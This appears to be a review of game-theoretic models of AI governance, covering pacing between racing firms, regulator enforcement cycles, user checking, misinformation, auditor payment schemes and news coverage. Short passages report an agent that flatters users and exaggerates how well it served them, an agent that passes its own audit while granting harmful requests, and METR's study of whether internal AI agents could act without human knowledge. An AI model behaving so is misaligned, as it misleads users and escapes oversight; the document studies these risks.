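Under pacing, the two firms can slow down at different times. When one is ahead, only its capability determines the risk, so the follower can race at full speed without adding to the danger until it catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower closes the gap, and then both move at the speed of safety.

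Fudenberg and Koh work through a case that shows when a leader would give up its lead. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. Measured against its current rate of profit, racing at once is worth 0.345. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but the model's formulas give 0.370 if the rival joins in pacing. So the leader can have reason to slow down even while the follower races. Its choice depends on what the follower will do after catching up, and a promise about that would be worth more to the leader than a promise to slow down today.

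The leader may race a little further before pausing. If capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, it races for good, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous. Pacing can therefore become impossible if firms leave it too late. Faster safety research and more patience both favour pacing, but in at least one version of the model, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk however close safety comes to full speed.

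Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival can be ahead for some time before anyone finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. In the example above, with a constant yearly risk of 6% and a discount rate of 15%, the limit is about two years. If profits, risk and discounting all moved ten times as fast, it would be about eleven weeks. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators working inside the company. An outsider can check this commitment, unlike a promise to be careful.

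In this model, firms keep to the agreement because breaking it would start a race. Firms that simply copied whoever earned more would not keep to it, because a race would hurt the firms that complied as well as those that didn't. Imitators stop complying for the same reason when a disaster would hit the whole industry.

In this model, misuse affects the firms' choices only if it threatens their own profits. Suppose racing carries a 3% yearly risk of an accident that would destroy both firms. At that risk, the firms in the example above race. Now suppose the public is so frightened that a serious case of misuse would bring a permanent ban on both firms' products, and that this raises the total yearly risk from 3% to 6%. Pacing then becomes possible but not certain, because at 6% each firm also has to believe that the other will hold back.

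## Users, developers and regulators who adapt to one another

The institution that enforces pledges in Han and colleagues' model costs nothing to run and never misses a breach. A real regulator has to pay for staff and tests, and may be tempted to save the money. Alalawi and colleagues modeled this problem in a paper posted in 2024 and published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2026. In their model, regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and users choose whether to adopt AI. Users, developers and regulators each tend to copy the more successful members of their own group, so public wariness can grow or fade depending on what developers and regulators do.

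### What each side earns

One user, one developer and one regulator meet in each game. If the user adopts the product, they earn:

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R-c_R$ |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R$ |
| Defects | Enforces | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P-u$ | $b_R-c_R-v$ |
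| Defects | Doesn't enforce | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P$ | $b_R$ |

Here $c_P$ is the cost of safety, $c_R$ the cost of enforcement, $u$ the penalty and $v$ the regulator's cost of imposing it. The regulator's income $b_R$ depends on adoption. If the user refuses the product, nobody earns anything, but a compliant developer still pays for safety and an enforcing regulator still pays for enforcement.

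The number ε is the value of an unsafe product to the user, relative to that of a safe one. At ε = 0.5, the unsafe product is half as good as the safe one, and at ε = −0.5, it harms the user half as much as the safe one helps.

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Compliance always costs $c_P$, and it saves a developer the penalty only when the user adopts and the regulator enforces. It therefore pays when

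$$u\,x\,z>c_P$$

With the paper's penalty of 1.5 and safety cost of 0.5, developers do better by complying only if xz, the share of users who adopt times the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds one third. If 60% of users adopt and half the regulators enforce, xz is 0.30 and developers do better by defecting. Users who stay away therefore also weaken the penalty, because in this model a regulator can punish only a developer whose product somebody has adopted.

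Users do better by adopting when y + ε(1 − y) is positive. This requires more than a third of developers to be safe at ε = −0.5, and more than half at ε = −1. If ε is positive, users adopt regardless of how developers behave.

In this model, ε covers only harm to the user, so fear of misuse pushes developers to comply only if the people who fear it are also the customers. A customer who wants help committing fraud may even prefer a product without safeguards.

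### Why nobody enforces without a reward

A regulator that enforces pays $c_R$, plus v whenever it catches somebody. Its gain from enforcing is

$$-c_R-x(1-y)v$$

which is always negative. The penalty u doesn't appear in it, so making the penalty harsher gives the regulator no reason to impose it. Its income is the same either way, because users can't tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one.

Enforcement therefore dies out, and then compliance does too. If unsafe products still benefit users, everyone ends up using unsafe AI. If they harm users, nobody adopts AI. For the case where unsafe products harm users, the 2024 preprint also lists another stable state, in which users adopt AI and developers comply even though no regulator enforces the rules. This contradicts the preprint's own equations, because a developer that drops its precautions in that state saves 0.5 and risks nothing, so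 others will copy it.

### Rewards for catching defectors lead to cycles

Suppose the government pays regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, and let R be this reward minus the cost v of imposing the penalty. The gain from enforcing becomes

$$-c_R+Rx(1-y)$$

With R = 1.5, an enforcement cost of 0.5 and universal adoption, regulators benefit from enforcing only when more than a third of developers defect. As more regulators enforce, more developers comply, until the share of defectors falls below a third. Regulators then enforce less, and developers start to defect again.

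The two sides balance when

$$y=1-\frac{c_R}{R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad z=\frac{c_P}{u}$$

which means two thirds of developers complying and one third of regulators enforcing. These formulas have a surprising consequence:

| Change | Developers complying at balance | Regulators enforcing at balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| Penalty doubled to 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Net reward doubled to 3 | 83% | 33% |
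| Enforcement cost halved to 0.25 | 83% | 33% |

In this model, a harsher penalty lets regulators do less work for the same level of compliance. The political scientist George Tsebelis made a similar argument about crime and policing in 1989. If fear of misuse leads a legislature to double the fines, the model predicts no lasting improvement in compliance unless enforcement also becomes cheaper or better rewarded. The penalty must still exceed the cost of safety. Otherwise, the system can settle in a state where regulators keep collecting rewards for catching developers that never reform.

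The preprint describes the swings as a stable limit cycle, meaning one that the system returns to after a disturbance. With everyone adopting, this appears to be wrong. Dividing one equation of the replicator dynamics by the other and integrating shows that, for these numbers, the quantity

$$y^2(1-y)\,z\,(1-z)^2$$

never changes. The system therefore goes round and round on whichever closed loop it started on. If half the developers comply and half the regulators enforce at the start, compliance swings between 43% and 86%. If it starts at 90% compliance and 10% enforcement, it swings between 24% and 95%. Nothing pulls the larger swings back towards the smaller ones, so the model can't predict how violent the cycle will be. But average compliance over a full cycle is two thirds on every loop. Adding a little random exploration to the equations makes the swings die down towards a point near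 the balance.

All this assumes that users keep using AI. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations with ε = −0.5, the cycle appeared when half of each group started out cooperating, but users gave up on AI when only a tenth of each group did. At ε = −1, users gave up even when half of each group started out cooperating. The model also has an equilibrium in which all three groups are mixed, though the preprint's formula for the share of regulators enforcing there mistakenly omits the enforcement cost. With the formula corrected and ε = −0.5, half of users adopt AI, a third of developers comply and two thirds of regulators enforce at this equilibrium. It is unstable, so a small change in these shares can send the system towards either the cycle or users giving up on AI.

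### Users who trust only good regulators

Now let users see each regulator's reputation, and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. This is conditional trust. A lazy regulator loses its income, and the gain from enforcing becomes

$$-c_R+b_Rx+Rx(1-y)$$

When everyone cooperates, x and y are both 1, so the last term is zero and $b_R-c_R$ remains. Full cooperation is therefore stable if the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. With an income of 4, an enforcement cost of 0.5 meets the first condition, but a cost of 5 does not.

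When enforcement costs 5, even a larger reward for catching defectors can't sustain full cooperation, because there would be nobody to catch. Conditional trust succeeds because regulators no longer depend on that reward. Full cooperation is then stable however harmful an unsafe product would be.

Stable cooperation survives small disturbances once it exists, but whether it is reached depends on how many users, developers and regulators cooperate at the start. With ε = −0.5, an enforcement cost of 0.5, no reward and users who are slow to recover their confidence, the equations lead to full cooperation if half of each group cooperates initially. If only 30% of each group does, more regulators begin to enforce, but users meet too many unsafe products and leave before developers change. Regulators then lose their income and stop enforcing too.

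Caution can also leave users worse off. Alalawi and colleagues find that when enforcement is expensive and unsafe products are still worth having, conditional trust reduces adoption, because users wait for an approval that regulators can't afford to give. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the products could harm people other than their users, which the model doesn't include.

How well the model fits also depends on where the regulator's money comes from. It fits a private auditor that loses clients when users don't value its approval. It usually doesn't fit a government agency, because the agency's budget doesn't fall when users ignore its approvals, and a scandal may even bring it more money. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play this game, suggests taxing the sale of AI products or having governments invest more in regulation as adoption grows.

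### How many users have to care?

Users in this version can only trust conditionally or refuse, but suppose some trust blindly. If all developers comply and a share k of users is conditional, a regulator that stops enforcing saves the enforcement cost of 0.5 and loses 4k, so it keeps enforcing as long as k is above one eighth. A fairly small minority of conditional users could therefore keep regulators enforcing for the benefit of all users, if the enforcement cost is low. At an enforcement cost of 2, half of users would have to be conditional.

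Selection does not maintain that minority. When all regulators enforce, blind and conditional users earn the same, so either can replace the other by chance. If a few regulators stop enforcing while developers are still safe, blind users do better, because they keep using safe products that conditional users refuse. The same weakness undermined developers who punish unsafe rivals, and it gets worse if users must make an effort to find out whether regulators enforce.

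Alalawi and colleagues recommend reducing that effort. They want a public register of models, so that users can match each evaluation to the system it covers, and they suggest that evaluators register their tests in advance. They also want governments to build their own expertise, because testing frontier systems takes the same costly hardware and talent that developers compete for. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) adds news coverage to the model as another possible source of reputation.

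They acknowledge that their model doesn't let users choose between rival products or developers move to a country with looser rules, and that it doesn't fully capture the race between companies. The last limitation is serious because the penalty of 1.5, though three times the cost of safety, is small next to the prize worth 150 per round that a developer stood to gain by cutting corners in the short race.

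### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* drops the regulator as a player and directly examines the effort users put into checking. It defines trust as checking less often, which distinguishes trusting a product from using it. Someone who reads every line of an AI system's output before using that output has adopted the system but doesn't trust it much.

A user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and never check, and some never adopt it. The other three types all begin by adopting and checking:

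- **Constant checkers** check every round, and adopt only if the developer was safe the last time.
- **Trusting checkers** relax after three safe rounds in a row and then check only a quarter of the time.
- **Distrustful checkers** give up after three unsafe rounds in a row and then look again only a quarter of the time.

Let k now stand for the cost of a check. A safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 from a sale, pays 0.5 for safety, and faces a penalty of 0.1 if its product is unsafe. The average payoffs per round are:

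| User | User's payoff with a safe developer | User's payoff with an unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Constant checker | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trusting checker | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrustful checker | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

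An unsafe developer sells to a checker once in ten rounds and then loses the customer. That loss is far larger than the penalty. If every user adopts at first, safety pays as soon as about 11% of them are checkers. (The figure comes from setting 3.5 equal to the average of 3.9 and 0.39, weighted by the two kinds of user.)

Checking benefits everyone, but it reduces only the checkers' payoffs. When all developers are safe, a user who never checks always gets a higher payoff than one who does. Checking therefore declines, and once it falls below 11%, developers start to defect again.

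In the paper's simulations of very large populations, low checking costs led developers to comply fully. At a cost of 0.5 per check, compliance swung between high and low. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, then developers became unsafe, and most users finally abandoned the product.

The payoffs explain this pattern rather well. For each cost, one can work out how many developers must be safe before checking and blind adoption pay the same:

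| Cost of a check | Developers safe at balance | Most successful kind of checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | Trusting |
| 0.5 | 49% | Distrustful |
| 1 | 20% | Distrustful |

In each case about 89% of users adopt blindly and 11% check. At a cost of 1 the balance is fragile, because once fewer than 17% of developers are safe, users do better by never adopting than by adopting blindly.

*Trust or Check?* rules out these mixed balances using conditions that hold only when an unsafe product still benefits its user, but its simulations assume that an unsafe product harms its user. Correcting this changes the result somewhat. The paper concludes that safe, widely adopted AI arises when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to do it at least occasionally. That is right for a state in which all developers are safe and no users check. But even at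 a penalty of 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety, low-cost checking can keep 93% of developers safe on average. A state with no adoption and no safety is also stable at these values, so a large enough loss of confidence could end both adoption and safety.

In this model, a penalty above 0.5 makes developers act safely without any checking, but only because the penalty applies automatically whenever somebody adopts an unsafe product. The model assumes that nobody has to detect the problem or pay for enforcement, which is a large assumption, as Alalawi and colleagues' model shows.

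The results don't depend entirely on imitation. The paper also simulates 100 users and 100 developers who learn from their own successes and failures, trying a random strategy 1% of the time. A few trusting checkers survived, and they kept most developers safe up to a cost of about 1 per check. At a cost of 2, checking died out and developers became unsafe. When users and developers experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, partly because that much experimenting with five strategies makes at least 6% of users check at any time, over half the number needed. Learners who reacted faster to recent results did worse because they gave up checking sooner.

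How easy it is to check a developer's compliance matters as much as the size of a fine. Published audits and standard documentation would make checking easier. They help most when users can see the danger, which they often can't when somebody else misuses the AI.

### A model of misinformation

The model in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to a model of misuse. In it, AI companies produce either real or false information, users adopt or ignore it, and the government regulates or does nothing.

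Let x now be the share of companies producing real information, y the share of users who adopt it and z the share of regulators who act. The gains from honesty, adoption and regulation are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Company:}\quad & y(R_1+L_1)+z(F+\alpha F)-C_1\\ \text{User:}\quad & x(V_1+V_2)-V_2-C_2+L_2\\ \text{Regulator:}\quad & xyR_2+B_g+D_g-C_3\end{aligned}$$

Honesty costs a company $C_1$. An honest company earns $R_1$ when users adopt its information, and a dishonest one loses $L_1$ in reputation. Users gain $V_1$ from real information, lose $V_2$ from false information, bear a cost of $C_2$ to adopt and lose $L_2$ by missing out. A government that regulates rewards honesty with $F$ and fines dishonesty $\alpha F$. Regulation costs $C_3$ and brings $B_g$, plus $R_2$ when users adopt real information. A government that does nothing loses $D_g$, partly because the public stops trusting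 it.

Fear of misuse raises two of these terms, $V_2$ for users who fear being deceived and $D_g$ for a government facing an angry public.

In one set of simulations, Li and colleagues set $R_1$ and $L_1$ to 3 each, the cost of honesty to 10 and the regulator's payoffs so that it always acts. With a reward of 2, their equations give three possibilities:

| Fine for false information | Outcome |
|---|---|
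| 2 or less | Companies produce false information and users ignore it |
| Between 2 and 8 | Depends on how many companies are honest and how many users adopt at the start |
| Above 8 | Companies are honest and users adopt their information |

The simulations started from 64 different mixtures of behaviour. A fine of 2 always ended in false information, and a fine of 20 always ended in honesty. The paper concludes that neither regulation nor market incentives can suppress misinformation alone, but its equations allow exceptions. A fine above 8 makes companies honest whatever users do, as long as the regulator acts. Honest information could also last without a regulator if the market rewarded honesty with more than it cost.

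In the middle range, users' fear of false information can make companies less honest. Suppose the fine is 4, every regulator acts, and initially 60% of companies are honest and 70% of users adopt their information. The equations lead to universal honesty if a user loses 4 from false information, as in the paper, but to universal dishonesty if the user loses 10. With the larger loss, users leave out of fear, so honest companies have no customers to reward them and dishonest ones have no reputation left to lose.

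Public fear encourages compliance more effectively through pressure on the regulator than through customers' choices. In the same example, regulation costs 9 and brings a direct benefit of 6, so the regulator acts even in a dishonest market if the penalty for doing nothing exceeds 3. If the penalty is below 2, it never acts. Public anger can therefore determine whether the regulator enforces the rules, even while customers' anxiety makes honesty less profitable.

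The model has no enforcement cycles because the government's incentive to regulate doesn't depend on catching anyone. This assumes that an inactive government loses $D_g$ even when every company is honest, but voters rarely punish a government for inaction when nothing has gone wrong. If the loss shrinks as false information disappears, regulating a fully honest market brings the government 7 and costs it 9. The government then stops regulating, and honesty costs companies 4 more than it earns them.

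The model also understates how much companies can gain from false information. In the model, a company earns nothing when users believe its false information, though such information spreads widely on social media. If false information sold as well as real information, honesty could survive only with a fine above 5 instead of 2. Companies in the model also write the falsehoods themselves, whereas much real misinformation comes from customers using a company's tools. Some of those customers would leave if the company added safeguards, so an honest company would lose sales as well as paying for the safeguards.

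## Paying auditors to look for unsafe development

A government that can't inspect AI companies itself can leave the work to private firms. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this arrangement, which they called a regulatory market, in 2019. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of them to show that it meets the targets. Bova and colleagues asked how the government should pay these firms if it can't tell which ones are competent. They called the firms regulators in their 2023 preprint and auditors in the 2024 journal version.

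The auditor's payoffs can matter more than the size of the penalty, as with public regulators. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies a setting where one AI model solves problems and another checks its work. In equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

### What a competent auditor changes

In the model, each of 50 auditors chooses to be good or blind. A good auditor pays for skilled staff and testing tools. It catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 on each company it audits. A blind auditor spends nothing, catches no unsafe companies and breaks even. The 50 AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave.

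The companies run the short race from the earlier sections. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, which still leaves it a one in three chance of beating a safe rival. With a speed advantage of 1.5, a setback risk of 0.60 and a prize worth 100 per round, a company earns:

| Company and rival | Under a blind auditor | Under a good auditor |
|---|---|---|
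| Safe, against a safe rival | 49 | 49 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | 44 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 30 | 19 |

(These payoffs leave out everyday sales, so they are slightly lower than before. The 44 includes the speed advantage, which seems to be missing from one cell of the published table.)

Against either kind of rival, a company earns the most by following a conditional strategy, in which it develops safely if its auditor is good and cuts corners if its auditor is blind.

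### Why a bounty fails

The obvious scheme is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A public that fears misuse may well prefer it, since the government pays only for results. Bova and colleagues called these payments "Bounty Incentives" in the preprint and "Adversarial Incentives" in the journal.

Their alternative is what they call a vigilant payment. Every auditor receives it, but loses it if a company it audited turns out to have been unsafe and the auditor missed it. With either payment set at 1.2, auditors earn:

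| What companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Blind auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant payment | Blind auditor, vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor earns less than a blind one in every row. A bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable while companies are always unsafe, but companies would respond by behaving safely, and good auditing would then stop being profitable. This would create an enforcement cycle like the one in the previous section.

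Conditional companies make this worse, because they are unsafe under blind auditors and safe as soon as a good one arrives. A good auditor never catches them, so no bounty is large enough to make it worth becoming one. Even with a bounty of 5, companies would be unsafe about 95% of the time. (This and the other long-run figures below are calculated from the published payoffs, for auditors that copy a colleague earning 1 more 95% of the time.)

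Bova and colleagues also warn that auditors paid for each unsafe company they catch might exaggerate what they find, especially when most companies are safe. They see the same problems in a reputation system that rates auditors by how many companies they expose. They don't object to ordinary bug bounties, where a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its own software and isn't punished for what they find.

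### Why the vigilant payment works, and why it sometimes stops working

The bottom row of the table shows why the vigilant payment works. When companies are conditional, a good auditor keeps the 1.2 and has 0.2 left after its costs. A blind auditor's companies cut corners, the government finds out, and the auditor ends up with nothing.

The top row shows how much this depends on companies behaving unsafely under blind auditors. If companies were safe regardless, a blind auditor would miss nothing and keep the whole 1.2, earning 1 more than a good auditor by not doing the work.

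This is also how good auditing breaks down. While all auditors are good, always-safe companies and conditional ones behave identically and earn the same, so always-safe companies can take over by chance. Auditors can then drop their tools and still collect the payment. Once no auditor can detect unsafe development, unsafe companies spread.

Recovery is slow because a good auditor earns less than a blind one when companies are always unsafe: it misses too many of them to keep its payment. Good auditing pays only after conditional companies replace the always-unsafe ones, again by chance. At a setback risk of 0.60, companies are safe about 65% of the time. Auditors and companies with perfect foresight would stay with good auditing and safe development permanently.

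Mixing the two schemes doesn't help. In the simulations, auditing survived when a tenth of the payment was a bounty, but collapsed when a fifth was. With a total payment of 1.2, setting aside a fifth for the bounty leaves 0.96 for vigilance, just short of the 1 that good auditing costs. A larger total payment should fix that.

### How good do auditors have to be?

The table shows the level that the risk of a setback must exceed for safety to spread when every auditor is good and the speed advantage is 1.5. I left out the small cost of precautions and assumed, like Bova and colleagues, that two unsafe companies caught together both lose the prize.

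| Share of unsafe companies an auditor catches | Safety spreads above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.35 |
| 80% | Any risk |

Developers as a group prefer safety above a risk of 0.33, so 60% detection makes their behaviour match their collective interest almost exactly. Bova and colleagues also arrive at about 60%. The detection rate calculated from the payoffs is 61% at any speed advantage, but it depends on the penalty. Auditors would need to catch only 45% of unsafe companies if they could shut them out of the race completely, but 73% if they could only slow them to the speed of a safe company. Bova and colleagues doubt that total exclusion is realistic, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour.

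Auditors who caught 80% of unsafe development would lead to over-regulation by this standard, though few real auditors are likely to be that effective soon.

The payment must exceed 1, the extra cost of good auditing, or good auditors lose money even when companies are conditional. If the payment is much larger, auditors stay good even when companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. The published formula puts this threshold at about 2.8, because an auditor facing unsafe companies keeps the payment only 36% of the time (0.6 squared, as if it had to catch both companies in a race). In the simulations, auditors already stay good at a payment of 2, which would fit an auditor that has to catch only one company.

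### Private auditors compared with a government inspector

Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that inspects companies directly, always looks, and catches the same 60%. The table compares the average payoff per company, before subtracting what the government spends:

| Who inspects | Setback risk 0.10 | Setback risk 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67 | 30 |
| Private auditors, vigilant payment of 1.2 | 66 | 42 |
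| Private auditors, vigilant payment of 3.5 | 43 | 48 |
| The government | 43 | 49 |

At a risk of 0.60, in the dilemma zone, the government does best because it never stops looking for unsafe development. At 0.10, in the innovation zone, companies cut corners whoever inspects them, and the government keeps catching them and slowing them down. Private auditors on the smaller payment mostly stop looking, since they can't deter these companies and would keep losing money. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe for a government that doesn't know the risk, but a payment of 3.5 removes it.

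The failsafe is an advantage only if the companies' payoffs are all that matter. Suppose again that the harm a setback does to outsiders is three times what a safe developer earns, so that safe development is better for society when the risk is above 0.11. At a risk of 0.20, auditors who catch 60% of unsafe development still don't deter anyone, and they stop looking if they are paid 1.2. They would have to catch 67% to make companies develop safely.

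Counting outside harm can change whether safety is preferable, as an example in the paper shows. For large language models that might spread misinformation, Bova and colleagues suppose, purely as an illustration, a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. Developers as a group then prefer safety only when the risk is above 75%, so auditing would mostly bring over-regulation. With the outside harm of 3, the threshold drops to 43% and safety becomes preferable, though auditors would have to catch about 80% of unsafe companies to achieve it. Bova and colleagues accept that outside harm matters. They find that auditing does much better once this harm reaches about 20% of the social benefit of getting the technology early, and that larger payments and higher detection rates are then justified.

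With 10 AI companies instead of 50, chance affects the companies' behaviour more, and fewer auditors are good in the dilemma zone, where good auditors are most useful. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference. The effect of having fewer companies is worrying because few work at the frontier.

### Failures that never come to light

The vigilant payment assumes that the government eventually discovers everything a blind auditor missed. Let q be the probability that it does, and g the payment. Among conditional companies, a good auditor earns g − 1 and a blind one now earns g(1 − q), so good auditing pays only if

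$$gq>1$$

With a payment of 1.2, more than 83% of missed failures must be discovered. If only a quarter are, the payment must exceed 4. This extension isn't in the paper. A government with poor information can therefore compensate by paying more, provided that auditors are still in business when it reclaims the money.

Misuse is hard to detect and trace. A fraud victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, and investigators may not be able to identify the company behind it. Public fear could help by giving journalists and officials a reason to look. Auditors would then have more to lose by missing unsafe development, so fear would indirectly support compliance.

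Bova and colleagues say the scheme works only if the government monitors AI companies independently, so the government still needs expertise even with private auditors. They also tested a fine for auditors whose clients cause a disaster. A large enough fine eliminated blind auditing at all but the lowest risks, but they warn that it might deter everyone from auditing if good auditors were also likely to be fined.

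### An audit can measure the wrong harm

In this model, every good auditor looks for the right thing. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) considers what happens when an audit looks for the wrong thing. The audit is a check that an AI agent runs on its own actions, with no outside auditor or regulator. One agent seeks its users' approval and exaggerates how well it has served them. The other weighs the harm each request would do, and may modify or refuse it. Users share their experiences and tend to switch to whichever agent seems better.

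In one setting where the exaggeration is worth 1, the careful agent looks 0.4 worse than its rival before users have learned from each other, and 0.7 better once they all have. If users learn equally about both agents, the careful one starts to gain when about 36% of them have taken in the evidence. Below such a tipping point, users gradually return to the agent that flatters them. A large community may also run out of money or patience before reaching it.

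The careful agent can be popular without doing any good. If its check gives great weight to deceit and little to greed, it can pass its own audit every time while granting greedy requests that hurt everyone else. Such an agent can win the market and leave the community worse off only if it is much more useful to the individual user than its rival, by about 0.8 on the same scale. Once it wins, users have no alternative to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake.

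The same could happen with company audits. If a government's targets cover accidents but not misuse, a good auditor is no more likely to detect misuse than a cheap one, and both receive the vigilant payment. Bova and colleagues also warn that when serious incidents become rare, governments may start judging auditors by the small deviations they spot, which makes sense only if the methods that find small problems also find the dangerous ones.

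### When auditors depend on the companies they audit

The model matches companies with auditors and doesn't let companies reward lenient ones, but a company could gain by doing so. At a setback risk of 0.60, a company earns 49 if it and its rival are both safe, and 60 if it alone cuts corners undetected. If auditors' and companies' payoffs are in the same units, the company could offer its auditor up to 11 per round to look away, about nine times the government's payment. If every company did this, each would end up with 30.

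Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards could outweigh the government's incentives, and that a captured auditor may be worse than none because it makes an unsafe company look safe. They think a market with many auditors is harder to capture than a single regulator. That seems right if the government assigns the auditors, but a company that chooses its own auditor has to capture only one.

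METR, a non-profit evaluator, is a current example of outside assessment of frontier developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. According to a forum post by elizabethbarnes, METR has to compete with the companies for staff, which makes its work expensive for the reason assumed in the model.

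METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission, rather than misuse by customers. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. They had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove confidential details. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without anyone being told.

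METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. But in May 2026, METR (2026) announced that part of a risk report by Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion.

An auditor that takes no money from the companies it assesses can still depend on them, because they control its access. The vigilant payment doesn't address this dependence. In the model, a company that is assigned a good auditor has to behave safely or risk getting caught, but a company in METR's pilot could also have left the pilot. Making assessment compulsory would remove that option, and an assessor that didn't have to worry about being invited back could argue harder over redactions.

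## News coverage and the reputation of developers

An assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. Journalists can publish without that access, and their stories reach customers directly. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled whether coverage could keep developers acting safely without a regulator. They had in mind real cases such as the Guardian's 2019 report that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from its voice assistant Siri, after which Apple apologised and made the reviews opt-in. In 2024, Vox revealed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses.

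### How many people have to read the careful outlet?

In the model, a user meets one developer at a time and decides whether to adopt its product. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow a careful news outlet, which costs k and is right about a developer with probability q. The rest follow a free outlet that guesses.

A developer earns $b_C$ when a user adopts its product and pays $c_C$ for safety. The user gains $b_U$ from a safe product and loses h from an unsafe one. On average they earn:

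| User | User's payoff with a safe developer | User's payoff with an unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | $b_U$ | $-h$ | $b_C-c_C$ | $b_C$ |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | $-c_C$ | 0 |
| Follows the careful outlet | $qb_U-k$ | $-(1-q)h-k$ | $qb_C-c_C$ | $(1-q)b_C$ |
| Follows the free outlet | $0.5b_U$ | $-0.5h$ | $0.5b_C-c_C$ | $0.5b_C$ |

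In three of the four rows, a developer sells just as much whether it is safe or not, so safety only costs it money. Readers of the careful outlet are the exception. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. If r is their share of all users, safety pays when

$$r>\frac{c_C}{(2q-1)\,b_C}$$

With an outlet that is right 90% of the time and a safety cost of one fifth of the benefit from adoption, this is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of users. The number rises quickly as the outlet gets worse or safety gets more expensive:

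| Accuracy of the careful outlet | Readers needed if safety costs a fifth of the benefit | Readers needed if it costs half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 25% | 63% |
| 80% | 33% | 83% |
| 70% | 50% | Even 100% isn't enough |
| 60% | 100% | Even 100% isn't enough |

The benefit here consists only of sales and leaves out the prize in the short race, which readers could seldom outweigh.

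### Why careful readers don't take over

Suppose a safe product is worth 0.4 to the user, an unsafe one costs the user 0.8, and the careful outlet costs 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. These are values from one of the paper's runs. If y is the share of developers that are safe, following the outlet pays better than adopting everything when

$$0.72(1-y)>0.04y+0.05$$

The left side is the harm that readers avoid, and the right side is what they lose through false alarms plus the price. The two sides are equal when 88% of developers are safe.

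This produces the same kind of cycle that occurs when users check products themselves. Once over 88% of developers are safe, users who adopt every product get the benefit without paying for news, so other users copy them. When fewer than a quarter of users read the news, developers start cutting corners, and they continue until reading is worth the price again.

Fear has two opposite effects, which the paper doesn't work out. If users expect to lose 1.6 instead of 0.8 from an unsafe product, they keep reading the news until 94% of developers are safe, so the cycle centers on a higher level of safety. But more fearful users also give up on AI sooner. With an expected loss of 1.6, reading the news is better than never adopting only if more than 40% of developers are safe, compared with 30% for an expected loss of 0.8.

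### When cooperation collapses

For all realistic parameter values, the model also has a stable state in which nobody adopts AI and no developer takes safety precautions. It is stable because a developer who alone starts taking precautions pays for them without selling anything, and a user who alone starts following the news pays an outlet that mostly advises against buying.

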